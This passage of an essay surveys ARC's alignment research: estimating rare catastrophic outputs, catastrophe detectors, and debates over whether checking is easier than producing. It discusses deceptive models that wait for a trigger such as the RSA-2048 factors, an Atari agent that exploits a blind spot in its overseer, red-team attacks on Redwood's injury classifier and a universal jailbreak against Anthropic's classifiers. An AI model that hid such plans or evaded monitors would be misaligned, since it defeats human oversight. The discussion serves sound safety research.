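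Since 2025 ARC has organised much of its work around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every neural network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. If the network is M with C attached, its average output is the probability of catastrophe.

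The algorithm must also be "mechanistic". ARC has not formally defined this, but roughly it means that the algorithm works from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined are like those it has. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. Refusing to extrapolate makes sense for a deceptive model, whose behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even though it looks perverse for an ordinary network.

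An explanation could just state the average. To rule this out, ARC requires it to work for a large family of questions about the network, with too many answers to write down. The question is chosen at random after the explanation is written.

For rare events, matching sampling is a low standard. If a failure has a probability of one in a trillion, 10,000 samples will almost certainly include no failures, so the sampling estimate will be zero. An algorithm that always answered zero would be just as accurate. ARC is counting on an algorithm that can match sampling on every network, including those with almost no structure, to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. That may well happen, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

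Even if a good explanation exists, developers still have to find it. In a stronger version of the conjecture, a second process runs alongside training and builds the explanation in about the same time. This would roughly double the cost of the model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers explains why he thinks it is necessary to observe training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does when run. If a model's weights could hide its workings this way, examining them after training would be hopeless. He also admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning structure into a usable explanation, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

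### Results for random networks

ARC has made the most progress on problems with no learned structure to explain. By late 2025 it had algorithms that competed with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how many settings of the variables satisfy a random logical formula. It also had partial results for a network with two layers of weights, only the second of which was trained.

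The main result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They studied MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm tracks summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. Tracking more orders takes longer but gives a more accurate estimate if the network is wide enough.

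Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of fixed depth with n units per layer, their best algorithm can reach the same error as sampling in about 1/n the time. The proof covers a restricted class of networks and applies only when the permitted error is small. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, sampling was better than the most detailed version they ran.

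They also estimated the probability of a rare event, an output exceeding a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm kept its error under 30 per cent for probabilities down to about one in 570,000. It still beat every alternative they tried when the probability was nearly one in 57 million. This is probably the best evidence yet that a network's structure can be used to make useful estimates of events that sampling would never show. The networks were untrained, though, so nothing in them resembled a plan or a hidden trigger.

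Because the estimates vary smoothly with the weights, Wu and colleagues could also use them to train a small network to imitate a random one. The small network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees hold only for random weights, and each training step makes the weights less random. Extending the method to trained networks remains an open problem.

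In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders with a prize contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants receive the weights of random MLPs and estimate their average outputs within a fixed compute budget. Any method is allowed, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

In the first main round, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, the leading methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep for the second round, which closed on 17 October 2026, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance.

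*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the first round, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. Small errors at each layer accumulate through the network. Some of the best published entries combined structural calculation with sampling. They used a quick calculation to find units that are almost always off or almost always on, then used their samples on the rest. The survey covers only published methods, so it leaves out the teams at the top of the leaderboard, which had published nothing.

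The contest is weaker evidence against ARC's plan than it may seem, because contestants estimate average outputs of a kind that sampling estimates well, whereas sampling is useless for very rare events. But it does show that depth is a problem for structural methods even in networks with no hidden behavior. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1 to 8 in the first round and 1 to 64 in the second. Large language models are much wider than they are deep, so depth alone may not rule the method out. The effect of training on the method is a much bigger unknown.

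### Which inputs to estimate over

Matolcsi wrote his critique in 2025, before the paper on random networks came out, but most of his objections would apply even if the method worked on trained networks. Several concern the distribution D.

Suppose M behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these properties appears twice in 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so an analysis of M's weights may not capture it.

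According to Matolcsi, ARC answers that the estimate only has to reflect correlations the model has learned. He finds this reasonable, but thinks it makes the estimates nearly useless for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot that gives angry replies to certain prompts, because the model has probably learned nothing about how often such prompts will arrive.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* more recently proposes that researchers learn about the world's data from samples and keep the mechanistic analysis for the model. Sampling the data is safe because nothing has shaped it to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model's weights that way. This seems right about deception, but researchers would still have too little data, since two examples of each property cannot show how the three properties are related. They would need good assumptions about the general form of the data,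 and the post says ARC has spent very little time on this.

Instead of predicting the real rate of catastrophe, developers could train M to lower the estimated rate on every distribution an adversary can find. Matolcsi thinks this is promising in a modest form, as a better kind of adversarial training. He doubts the ambitious form, because the adversary would have to describe a distribution of only realistic inputs and suspect that M might fail somewhere in it, without being able to name an input on which M fails. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training would lower it without lowering the risk.

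ARC has suggested constructing D by adding noise to the training data, or by treating the red team's whole procedure for producing inputs as a distribution. With enough noise, D covers every possible input, but most of those inputs would be gibberish, and the realistic catastrophic ones might have almost no probability. A very wide distribution also makes false alarms a bigger problem. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that a model could not meet it by accident. Estimation therefore depends partly on the quality of the detector.

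### The model that waits for a factorisation

A model that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048 is a hard case for estimation as well as for red teams. ARC argued that a deceptive model will generally sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. This model won't, because it can check the factors without error by multiplying them and comparing the result. The adversary could include random guesses at the factors in D, but the chance that a random number of the right length is one of the two primes is less than one in 10³⁰⁷. A perfect estimator would then report a probability of about that size. As Matolcsi says, any training signal from it would be too small to distinguish from noise, and the model would keep its plan.

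ARC acknowledges the problem. *Competing with sampling* says that developers must be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from, so that they can train the behaviour out of M without factoring the number. Such a distribution would serve the same purpose as Hubinger's pseudo-inputs. In principle, a structural estimator could work out what M would do if its check succeeded, which no search could do. Matolcsi thinks nobody has proposed a way to do this.

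Even then, the red team has to think of the signal the model is waiting for. Instead of the factors of RSA-2048, a model could wait for the answer to another puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check. ARC notes that it could also rely on its own prediction of what the future will look like. If the red team doesn't know which input the model is waiting for, or can't describe it, the estimate will miss it. ARC therefore hopes to understand the input distribution as well as the AI system does, which it says is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

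### Knowing as much as the model

Matolcsi worries most that the estimates cannot be made. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that it writes a response of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". A story could reach those words in an enormous number of unlikely ways, and he cannot see how anyone would add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web as it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds. He reports that ARC's usual reply is again that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, which may not be a demanding standard.

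One meaning Matolcsi considers is the information that training built into the weights, whether or not the model can use it in its reasoning. After a year of trying at ARC, he still could not explain what it would mean to know as much as the training process does about that 100-word response. The newer version of the matching sampling principle partly addresses this. It specifies how long the second process may take and how accurate its estimates must be, so researchers can at least test whether a method succeeds. Nobody has yet done so for a fully trained network of any size.

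It could also mean the probability that a scheming model uses when it plans. A model waiting for a signal must have some estimate of how likely the signal is, which developers would very much want to know. Matolcsi thinks estimation turns back into ELK in this case, since getting the number out of an uncooperative model is like getting it to report the colour of a ball. He adds that following distributions through a network seems irrelevant here, because the information is in the one moment when the model makes its plan.

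ARC prefers estimation to ELK partly because an event's probability is mathematically well defined once the input distribution D is fixed, whereas ELK relies on informal concepts, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. But if a model is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, choosing D well requires knowing what the model expects to see. If Matolcsi is right, researchers need ELK to solve the estimation problem for such models, which are the ones they most need to catch, even though they can define the problem without it.

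## Whether a perfect detector would already amount to a solution

A worry like Matolcsi's about estimation also applies to the detector. If developers could use a perfect detector C to get a safe system, and could use a safe system to get C, then assuming C amounts to assuming a solution to alignment.

Each half of that argument is what computer scientists call a reduction, which shows that anyone with a solution to one problem could use it to solve another.

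### From a detector to a safe system

Suppose the detector C is perfect and takes almost no compute to run. Developers can then use it to filter the proposals of any capable model, even one they don't trust. If C answers in time and doing nothing is safe, this filtering prevents catastrophe without anyone retraining the model or looking inside it.

Some theory supports the idea that a checker can do much of a producer's work. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that when a language model has to write text that meets a constraint, access to a verifier can make an intractable problem tractable, even in very simple settings. But that verifier helps more than C would, because it checks whether unfinished text can still be continued in a way that meets the constraint, while C judges only complete proposals. Guessing a password of 40 binary digits takes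 about 550 billion attempts on average if the checker responds only to complete passwords, but at most 40 questions if it also indicates whether the digits so far are right. Filtering with C therefore works well when acceptable proposals are common and badly when they are rare.

Filtering also leaves developers without a way to rank the proposals that pass, so even a perfect C leaves out a substantial part of alignment. C returns the same answer for a cure for malaria as for a blank page. A filtered model can still waste money, cheat its users or do its job badly, as long as the harm stays below C's threshold. Christiano's division puts the task of telling good proposals from merely harmless ones in the low-stakes half of alignment, and the robot chief executive shows how hard that task can be.

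A real C would make mistakes, and false alarms look like the safest kind to make. They have a cost even so. Imagine a model that proposes a catastrophe one time in 100, and a C that misses one catastrophe in a million. If C passes nearly everything harmless, about one answer in 100 million is catastrophic. If C passes only one harmless proposal in a thousand, the model makes about a thousand proposals for every answer that gets through, and each proposal is another chance for C to miss something. The rate rises to about one in 100,000. (A more cautious C would normally miss fewer catastrophes too, so the comparison exaggerates the effect.)

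Developers could probably build a detector C today that passes only designs human engineers already understand completely, but a model filtered that way would hardly be more useful than the engineers. The Alignment Research Center rules this out by assuming that some useful model M almost never triggers C. This is a strong assumption, because C must recognise as harmless at least some plans that people could not have produced. It probably contains much of what critics find hard about detection.

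At the other extreme, a C that is perfect on every possible action would be more than the defenders need. Releasing M to the public is also an action, so developers could give C a description of the release, including M's weights, and learn whether large-scale harm will follow. One call to C would then answer the question that ARC hopes to answer by estimation. The defenders' problem exists only if C can evaluate nothing bigger than, say, an individual blueprint. That limit is hard to keep because an engineering assistant might well propose building and releasing another AI system.

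### From an aligned model to a detector

For the other reduction, suppose developers have an aligned model at least as capable as M. They show it each action M proposes and ask whether the action would be catastrophic. The aligned model is trying to help, so it answers as truthfully as it can, and its answers serve as C.

Even if the aligned model is as capable as M, it might miss a flaw in M's plan, because hiding a flaw may be easier than finding it, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than recovering them from their product. The aligned model could refuse to approve any plan it doesn't understand, but then developers would have the overcautious C again.

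The answers also have to be right in rare cases. M's catastrophic proposals may be unlike anything in the aligned model's training data, and a model that is honest and accurate on ordinary questions could fail on them. ARC asks only for a reasonable chance of catching each catastrophe, so a model that is usually right might be good enough, provided there is no kind of catastrophe it consistently misses.

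A bigger gap in the critics' argument is that they treat "safe" and "aligned" as the same thing. Filtering with C gives developers a system that never does anything catastrophic. To recover C from that system, they need it to tell them the truth about other systems' plans. A program that outputs nothing is safe, but it cannot tell anyone whether a blueprint is dangerous. A filtered model might answer that question, and C would block any false assurance that led to disaster, but then C is still doing the detecting.

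So the two reductions do not form a loop. A sufficiently able aligned model is enough to give developers C, and a C that takes little compute is enough to give them a safe system, at least where waiting and refusing are acceptable. An aligned model is therefore at least as hard to build as C, and C is at least as hard to build as a safe system, which means C could be easier than alignment. Critics could close the loop by assuming a stronger C that also rates how good each outcome would be, but ARC does not assume this in its engineering example.

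### Why equivalent problems can be worth separating

Even if detecting catastrophes and solving alignment turned out to be equivalent problems, the equivalence could be useful. Researchers make use of many such equivalences in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. For example, 3-SAT is one of thousands of NP-complete problems, each of which can be efficiently translated into any other. Engineers often translate a scheduling problem into a logical formula and give it to a program built for solving formulas, because people have spent decades improving those programs.

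C could likewise be equivalent to alignment and still be the better thing to work on, because researchers can test a yes-or-no classifier on examples more easily than they can test a model's intentions. But the equivalence would still be a problem for ARC's plan. Building C would require doing all the work of alignment, so ARC could not treat C as a component to add later. It would also be a reason to distrust any C that seemed easy to build.

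### An equivalence for image classifiers

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved an equivalence for image classifiers and used it to test claims that seemed too good to be true. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A robust classifier must correctly label any image altered by no more than some distance ε. Many researchers thought it would be easier to build a detector, which must label unaltered images correctly but may reject altered ones.

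Tramèr showed how to turn a detector that is robust up to distance ε into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives that image.

If somebody alters a photograph of a cat by at most ε/2, the search always finds something, because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the original. A robust detector gives no wrong labels at that distance, so the label is "cat". The classifier fails on no larger a share of photographs than the detector does.

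Conversely, given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, developers can build a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. This detector may wrongly reject some unaltered images. Tramèr compares his construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes every binary digit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three but can correct only one.

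The search in step 2 is far too slow for a real neural network, so nobody could use the resulting classifier. Tramèr still thinks its existence would be surprising. The evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. A very good detector would therefore imply a breakthrough in classification that nobody knows how to achieve by using more computation.

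He applied this test to 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. The results for one detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, implied a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy, when the best existing one reached 30 per cent. Another paper reported good results on handwritten digits against alterations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another. Most of the papers had tested their detectors on fixed attacks and not on attackers who adapted to the detector. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

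Tramèr also looked at systems with mathematically guaranteed robustness, and there the theorem fits almost exactly. A classifier with 39 per cent guaranteed accuracy implies that a slow detector exists with the same accuracy at twice the distance. The best practical detector reached 37 per cent.

The theorem does not show that detecting catastrophes is as hard as alignment. Its proof requires a measure of distance under which images close to an ordinary photograph share that photograph's correct label. Similar plans need not share a label, because changing one valve in the design of a chemical plant can make a harmless plan deadly. Tramèr's result does not even cover adversarial patches, which alter one region of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a proper distance. His detector also already labels ordinary images, whereas C never produces a plan.

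The point about computation does carry over. Tramèr's equivalence ignores how much computation the search takes, and he thinks an efficient version is implausible, at least by his method. Christiano's hardening loop similarly gets a safe M from C only with unlimited computation. Critics may therefore be right that C solves the problem in principle, but everything ARC works on concerns the computation this would take.

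Tramèr's point about data, however, supports the critics. If developers lack knowledge of which actions are catastrophic, a faster search will not supply it. He leaves open whether researchers should keep studying both detection and classification. Work on either might produce ideas for the other, but without progress on both, work on one can only achieve what the slow construction already does, but faster, which for ARC would be most of the achievement.

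### Whether checking is easier than producing

If checking a plan is generally much easier than producing one, people should be able to build C long before anyone builds a model that requires it. But C is a very large assumption if checking is just as hard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people could not check any plan powerful enough to end the danger from AI. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argues that a system smarter than people will consider options they would never think of, and that its plans take effect in a world they only partly understand. In the same way, someone in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for an air conditioner could not tell why cold air comes out. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of a system's plan, the system must be much weaker than they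 are in that field, and so too weak to produce a plan that would end the danger.

A simple program can check a mathematical proof that no person could have found, because the proof contains everything the program needs and its correctness doesn't depend on how the world responds to it. Mathematics is therefore only an apparent counterexample, since C has to evaluate what happens after somebody carries out a plan.

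Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He gives little argument for this, and adds that it is not part of his central plan for alignment. He also concedes that developers probably can't build a reward function that an arbitrarily smart AI could safely maximise as hard as it can. He is most hopeful about a reward function that gets smarter alongside the model, so his optimism gives little support to a C that developers build once and then leave alone.

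Critics expect planners to become too capable for checkers to judge. For example, a checker might reliably judge plans that extend a day ahead, then fail when the planner learns to plan years ahead. Christiano answers that both can learn from the same data, perhaps as two outputs of one network, so anyone who expects the checker to fall behind should say what the planner can learn that the checker can't. That is a fair demand, but the network may still use a fact when it plans and fail to use it when it answers questions about the plan. Getting the network to use what it knows in its answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

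In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. He thinks people get the opposite intuition from problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords, which computer scientists chose to study partly because their solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

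One commenter, who is optimistic about checking, objects that people rarely need to judge arbitrary cases. If somebody asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely over, they can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it precisely. If they ask for a program that stops and get one they can't understand, they can reject it. This argument is a good defence of a cautious C, which can reject whatever it can't follow. The defence works only if some useful plans are easy to follow, which is again ARC's assumption about a useful M.

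A pessimist in the same discussion answers that rejecting borderline cases does not help against an adversary, who will look for plans that seem clear but aren't. The pessimist argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. The optimist replies that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that people can delegate work as long as cheating has a meaningful chance of being caught.

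Optimists and pessimists may both be right, because they have different standards in mind. A checker with only a meaningful chance of detecting a catastrophe is not reliable enough to use as a filter, but it is close to what ARC requires of C in training. The critics' reduction from C to a safe system needs the near-perfect checker that pessimists think is impossible, but ARC's own plan can work with the kind that optimists think they can build, provided it has no blind spots.

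The optimist also proposes having AI systems look for flaws. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but if a model points to a suspicious line of code and supplies an input that triggers the bug, a person can usually confirm it easily. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he calls "evaluation is easier than generation" the principle behind using AI to help people oversee AI.

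Confirming one flaw in a plan does not show that it has no others. Another commenter asks how people would know when to stop, since fixing every bug an AI system reports does not justify believing it when it reports none. C has the same difficulty, because a pass means that no route from the plan leads to disaster. One disastrous route is enough to refute that claim, but there may be no short argument that confirms it.

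The evidence in the discussion is thin. The optimist looked at entries in a contest where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them. The pessimist replies that people would mostly fail to notice the counterexamples that matter, so not having seen any proves little. The optimist answers that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how the difficulty grows. That would be a better test than any example from either side, although it could find only flaws that somebody eventually recognises.

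A formal result also supports the optimists. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalizes and proves the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements somebody else has supplied. This is compatible with Wentworth's example, in which the producer chooses the program and the checker gets no help. Developers could provide that help by requiring M to supply an argument that its plan is harmless, and rejecting the plan if the argument is too hard to follow. This can work well for software. But for a plan that acts on the world, nobody has a formal definition of "harmless" for M to argue about, and M might be better at writing persuasive arguments than correct ones.

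Wentworth later came to see this question as the root of his disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. When Wentworth assumes this and works out the consequences, he reaches mostly the same views on AI as Christiano.

But not all pessimists about checking think it is the core of alignment. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in 2022 that most research plans neglect what he considers a hard part of the problem. He expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does, so that existing safeguards break when its abilities suddenly improve. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he adds that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything is harder than working out where to aim it. C helps with the second task, since it marks some outcomes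 to avoid. If Soares is right, developers could train M against a perfect C and still get a model that isn't aimed at avoiding catastrophes.

Yudkowsky agrees with him on this. The MIRI list includes, as a separate item, the claim that training a system on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective in new situations. Yudkowsky thinks this alone would defeat many plans, even if people could judge outputs perfectly. Two of the best-known pessimists therefore agree with the defenders that a hard problem remains once developers have C for training. Unlike ARC, they doubt that anyone is close to solving either problem.

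### Which half ARC expects to fail

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged that estimation was more likely to fail than detection. But it was setting a low bar for detection, because a catastrophe detector with no blind spots and very few false alarms can be useful even if it misses most catastrophes. ARC also said it did not know how to build a detector with the properties it assumed. Its judgement only compared the two halves, so both could be likely to fail.

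Working on the half that is more likely to fail makes sense if progress takes about the same effort in each. Suppose estimation has a 20 per cent chance of success and detection has a 40 per cent chance, and the two are independent. The whole plan then has an 8 per cent chance. Raising the chance for estimation by ten points brings the total to 12 per cent, whereas raising the chance for detection by ten points brings it only to 10. But if detection has had much less attention, progress there may take less effort, and detection could easily be the better half to work on.

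In 2026, "something to align to" seemed the most neglected part of the agenda to Winer, the Alignment Research Center researcher who wrote *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He means a mathematically well-defined function that takes a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and scores how good they are.

Developers could get C from his scoring function by flagging every score below some threshold, and the function would also provide the goal that C lacks. Winer considers defining it by what the model's user later decides, or by the model's own estimate of what an idealised version of the user would want. He prefers a modest form of the second, in which the model helps people stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future selves.

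He says a model could earn a good score by changing what the user believes instead of improving the world, and he calls telling these apart a real technical problem. C faces much the same problem when M proposes a plan that only looks harmless. Winer suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model towards either kind of target, but he says that nobody at ARC has worked out how and that ARC will not be able to test such methods for years.

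He allows the scoring function to be slow and impractical, which removes the computational difficulty that the defenders work on. The remaining problem is to define a standard that a clever model cannot satisfy by fooling people, which is the problem critics have in mind when they call detection the hard core. He does not say, however, that finding something to align to is harder than estimation.

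## Building a detector from human labels and weaker AI systems

Nobody has a formal definition of catastrophe, so researchers building a detector usually start from human judgement. A person watches an AI system and steps in when it is about to do something terrible, and a second program learns to imitate these interventions.

### A person watching every frame

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tried this on three Atari games. The researchers wanted an agent to master each game without causing a single catastrophe, even while it was learning. An ordinary agent cannot do this, because it learns that an action is bad only after trying it or a similar one. A person therefore watched the agent play a slowed-down version of the game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four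 and a half hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team chose stand-ins: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner, which the player avoids mostly by keeping away from a coyote. The agent can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Saunders and colleagues expected the method to be less useful when the fatal mistake comes long before the visible disaster. An engineering assistant could easily make such mistakes, since a dangerous design may look ordinary until somebody builds it.

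Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not in its training data, including one that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the team had wanted to eliminate them.

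The Road Runner agent could score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate then rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Labelling errors therefore caused many deaths even though the overseers could see everything that mattered.

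The team also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it rarely received the penalty and so forgot what it had learned. Its probability of a catastrophic action swung repeatedly between about one in a billion and 30 per cent. The agent stopped attempting catastrophes completely only when the researchers switched off learning and removed the randomness from its choices. A model M that keeps learning in use may therefore need a detector C for as long as it runs, whereas a fixed M might not.

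Human labour was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the seconds a person needs per observation by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The 166 is that low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that has learned to avoid them attempts one about every 100,000 observations, and a person who started watching at that stage would need about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the agent might take 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from, the overseer would need at least a year.

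The formula is discouraging for a detector of real catastrophes, because labelling takes more human time as the system gets safer. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, and calling the person back only when the agent nears something unfamiliar. Both ideas could save a lot of time in a game, but they are harder to apply to a doomsday device, because no agent should look for one outside a simulation.

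### Inventing the catastrophes

People can also write the examples themselves. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) did this for a story-writing program, where a catastrophe is a new sentence that injures a character. Like the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the team assumed an oversight process that could judge any example in training but would cost too much to run on every output in use. Human contractors served as that process, and the team trained a small language model to filter outputs in their place. Ziegler told Filan that he wanted a task only people could judge, because researchers with an automatic checker would be tempted to use it far more often than anybody could use a real oversight process.

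The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences from a story and one proposed continuation. The team then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it as the new examples came in:

1. Contractors wrote injuries by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit an example if they thought it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 5 per cent.
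2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful examples. Contractors labelled the paraphrases that also got past the classifier, which takes much less time than writing new ones.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

A filter that rejects everything is perfectly safe, so the team also measured how much the filter reduced the quality of the stories. They used a very cautious threshold, rejecting any continuation that scored above about 0.2 per cent. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet contractors preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would have meant no loss of quality. This is encouraging for a cautious C, but fiction is an easy case. A story can continue in many ways, whereas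 an engineering problem may have only a few good solutions, and a cautious filter might reject them all.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. The average rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 against the final one when contractors used the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't. But the training made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. The team labelled 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of these, so even with a test this large the team could not tell which version was best.

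Ziegler loosely matched these two measures to the two ways a deceptive model might get through training. The attacks test for a model that waits for a signal to misbehave, and the failure rate on ordinary inputs tests for one that misbehaves at random. The project made some progress on the first measure and none on the second.

### Redwood's second look

In September 2022 Redwood Research wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that the announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury, but the final system still did so on some randomly chosen prompts. In about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of describing an injury, apparently because the sentence went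 on to a strange list of patrol vehicles and night-time spying that the tool had helped to choose.

Redwood thinks it collected the wrong examples. It had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had slit a throat the day before. Few of the examples contained the blatant injuries that the classifier most needed to catch. Redwood also suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. It retrained the model only once while collecting examples with the final tool, and more frequent retraining might have forced contractors to find new tactics.

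The team did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails. The classifier was small even for 2022 and had learned little from the adversarial examples. It put the chance of injury below 50 per cent for more than 99 per cent of the tool-written examples held back from training, although most such examples did contain an injury. A larger model would probably have done much better.

Redwood concluded that injury was a poor stand-in for catastrophe, because a model can let an injury through simply by failing to understand the story. The catastrophes Redwood worries about take skill, such as hacking the data centre that runs the AI and feeding false data to the operators, so a capable model can avoid them just by not attempting them. This is a good argument about M, but it doesn't carry over to the detector C, which has to understand what M is doing. Developers should fear exactly this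 failure of understanding in a detector. The injury project was arguably a better test of detectors than of the models they would judge.

### Classifiers for weapons

In the closest recent work, Anthropic has built classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers monitor conversations for users trying to get round the model's own training, and they cut off harmful answers. Developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed, and use it to generate artificial training examples. This avoids most of the labelling that made the Atari method so laborious, since nobody has to wait for a catastrophe or write thousands of examples by hand.

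Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests. The accompanying paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes an updated version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Participants in a public contest then found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions.

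Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first design was weak partly because it judged questions and answers separately, and some answers look harmless without the question. Replacing the separate classifiers with one that reads both roughly halved the rate of serious failures, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to two in 226,000. This supports ARC's view that C may need to see M's input as well as its action.

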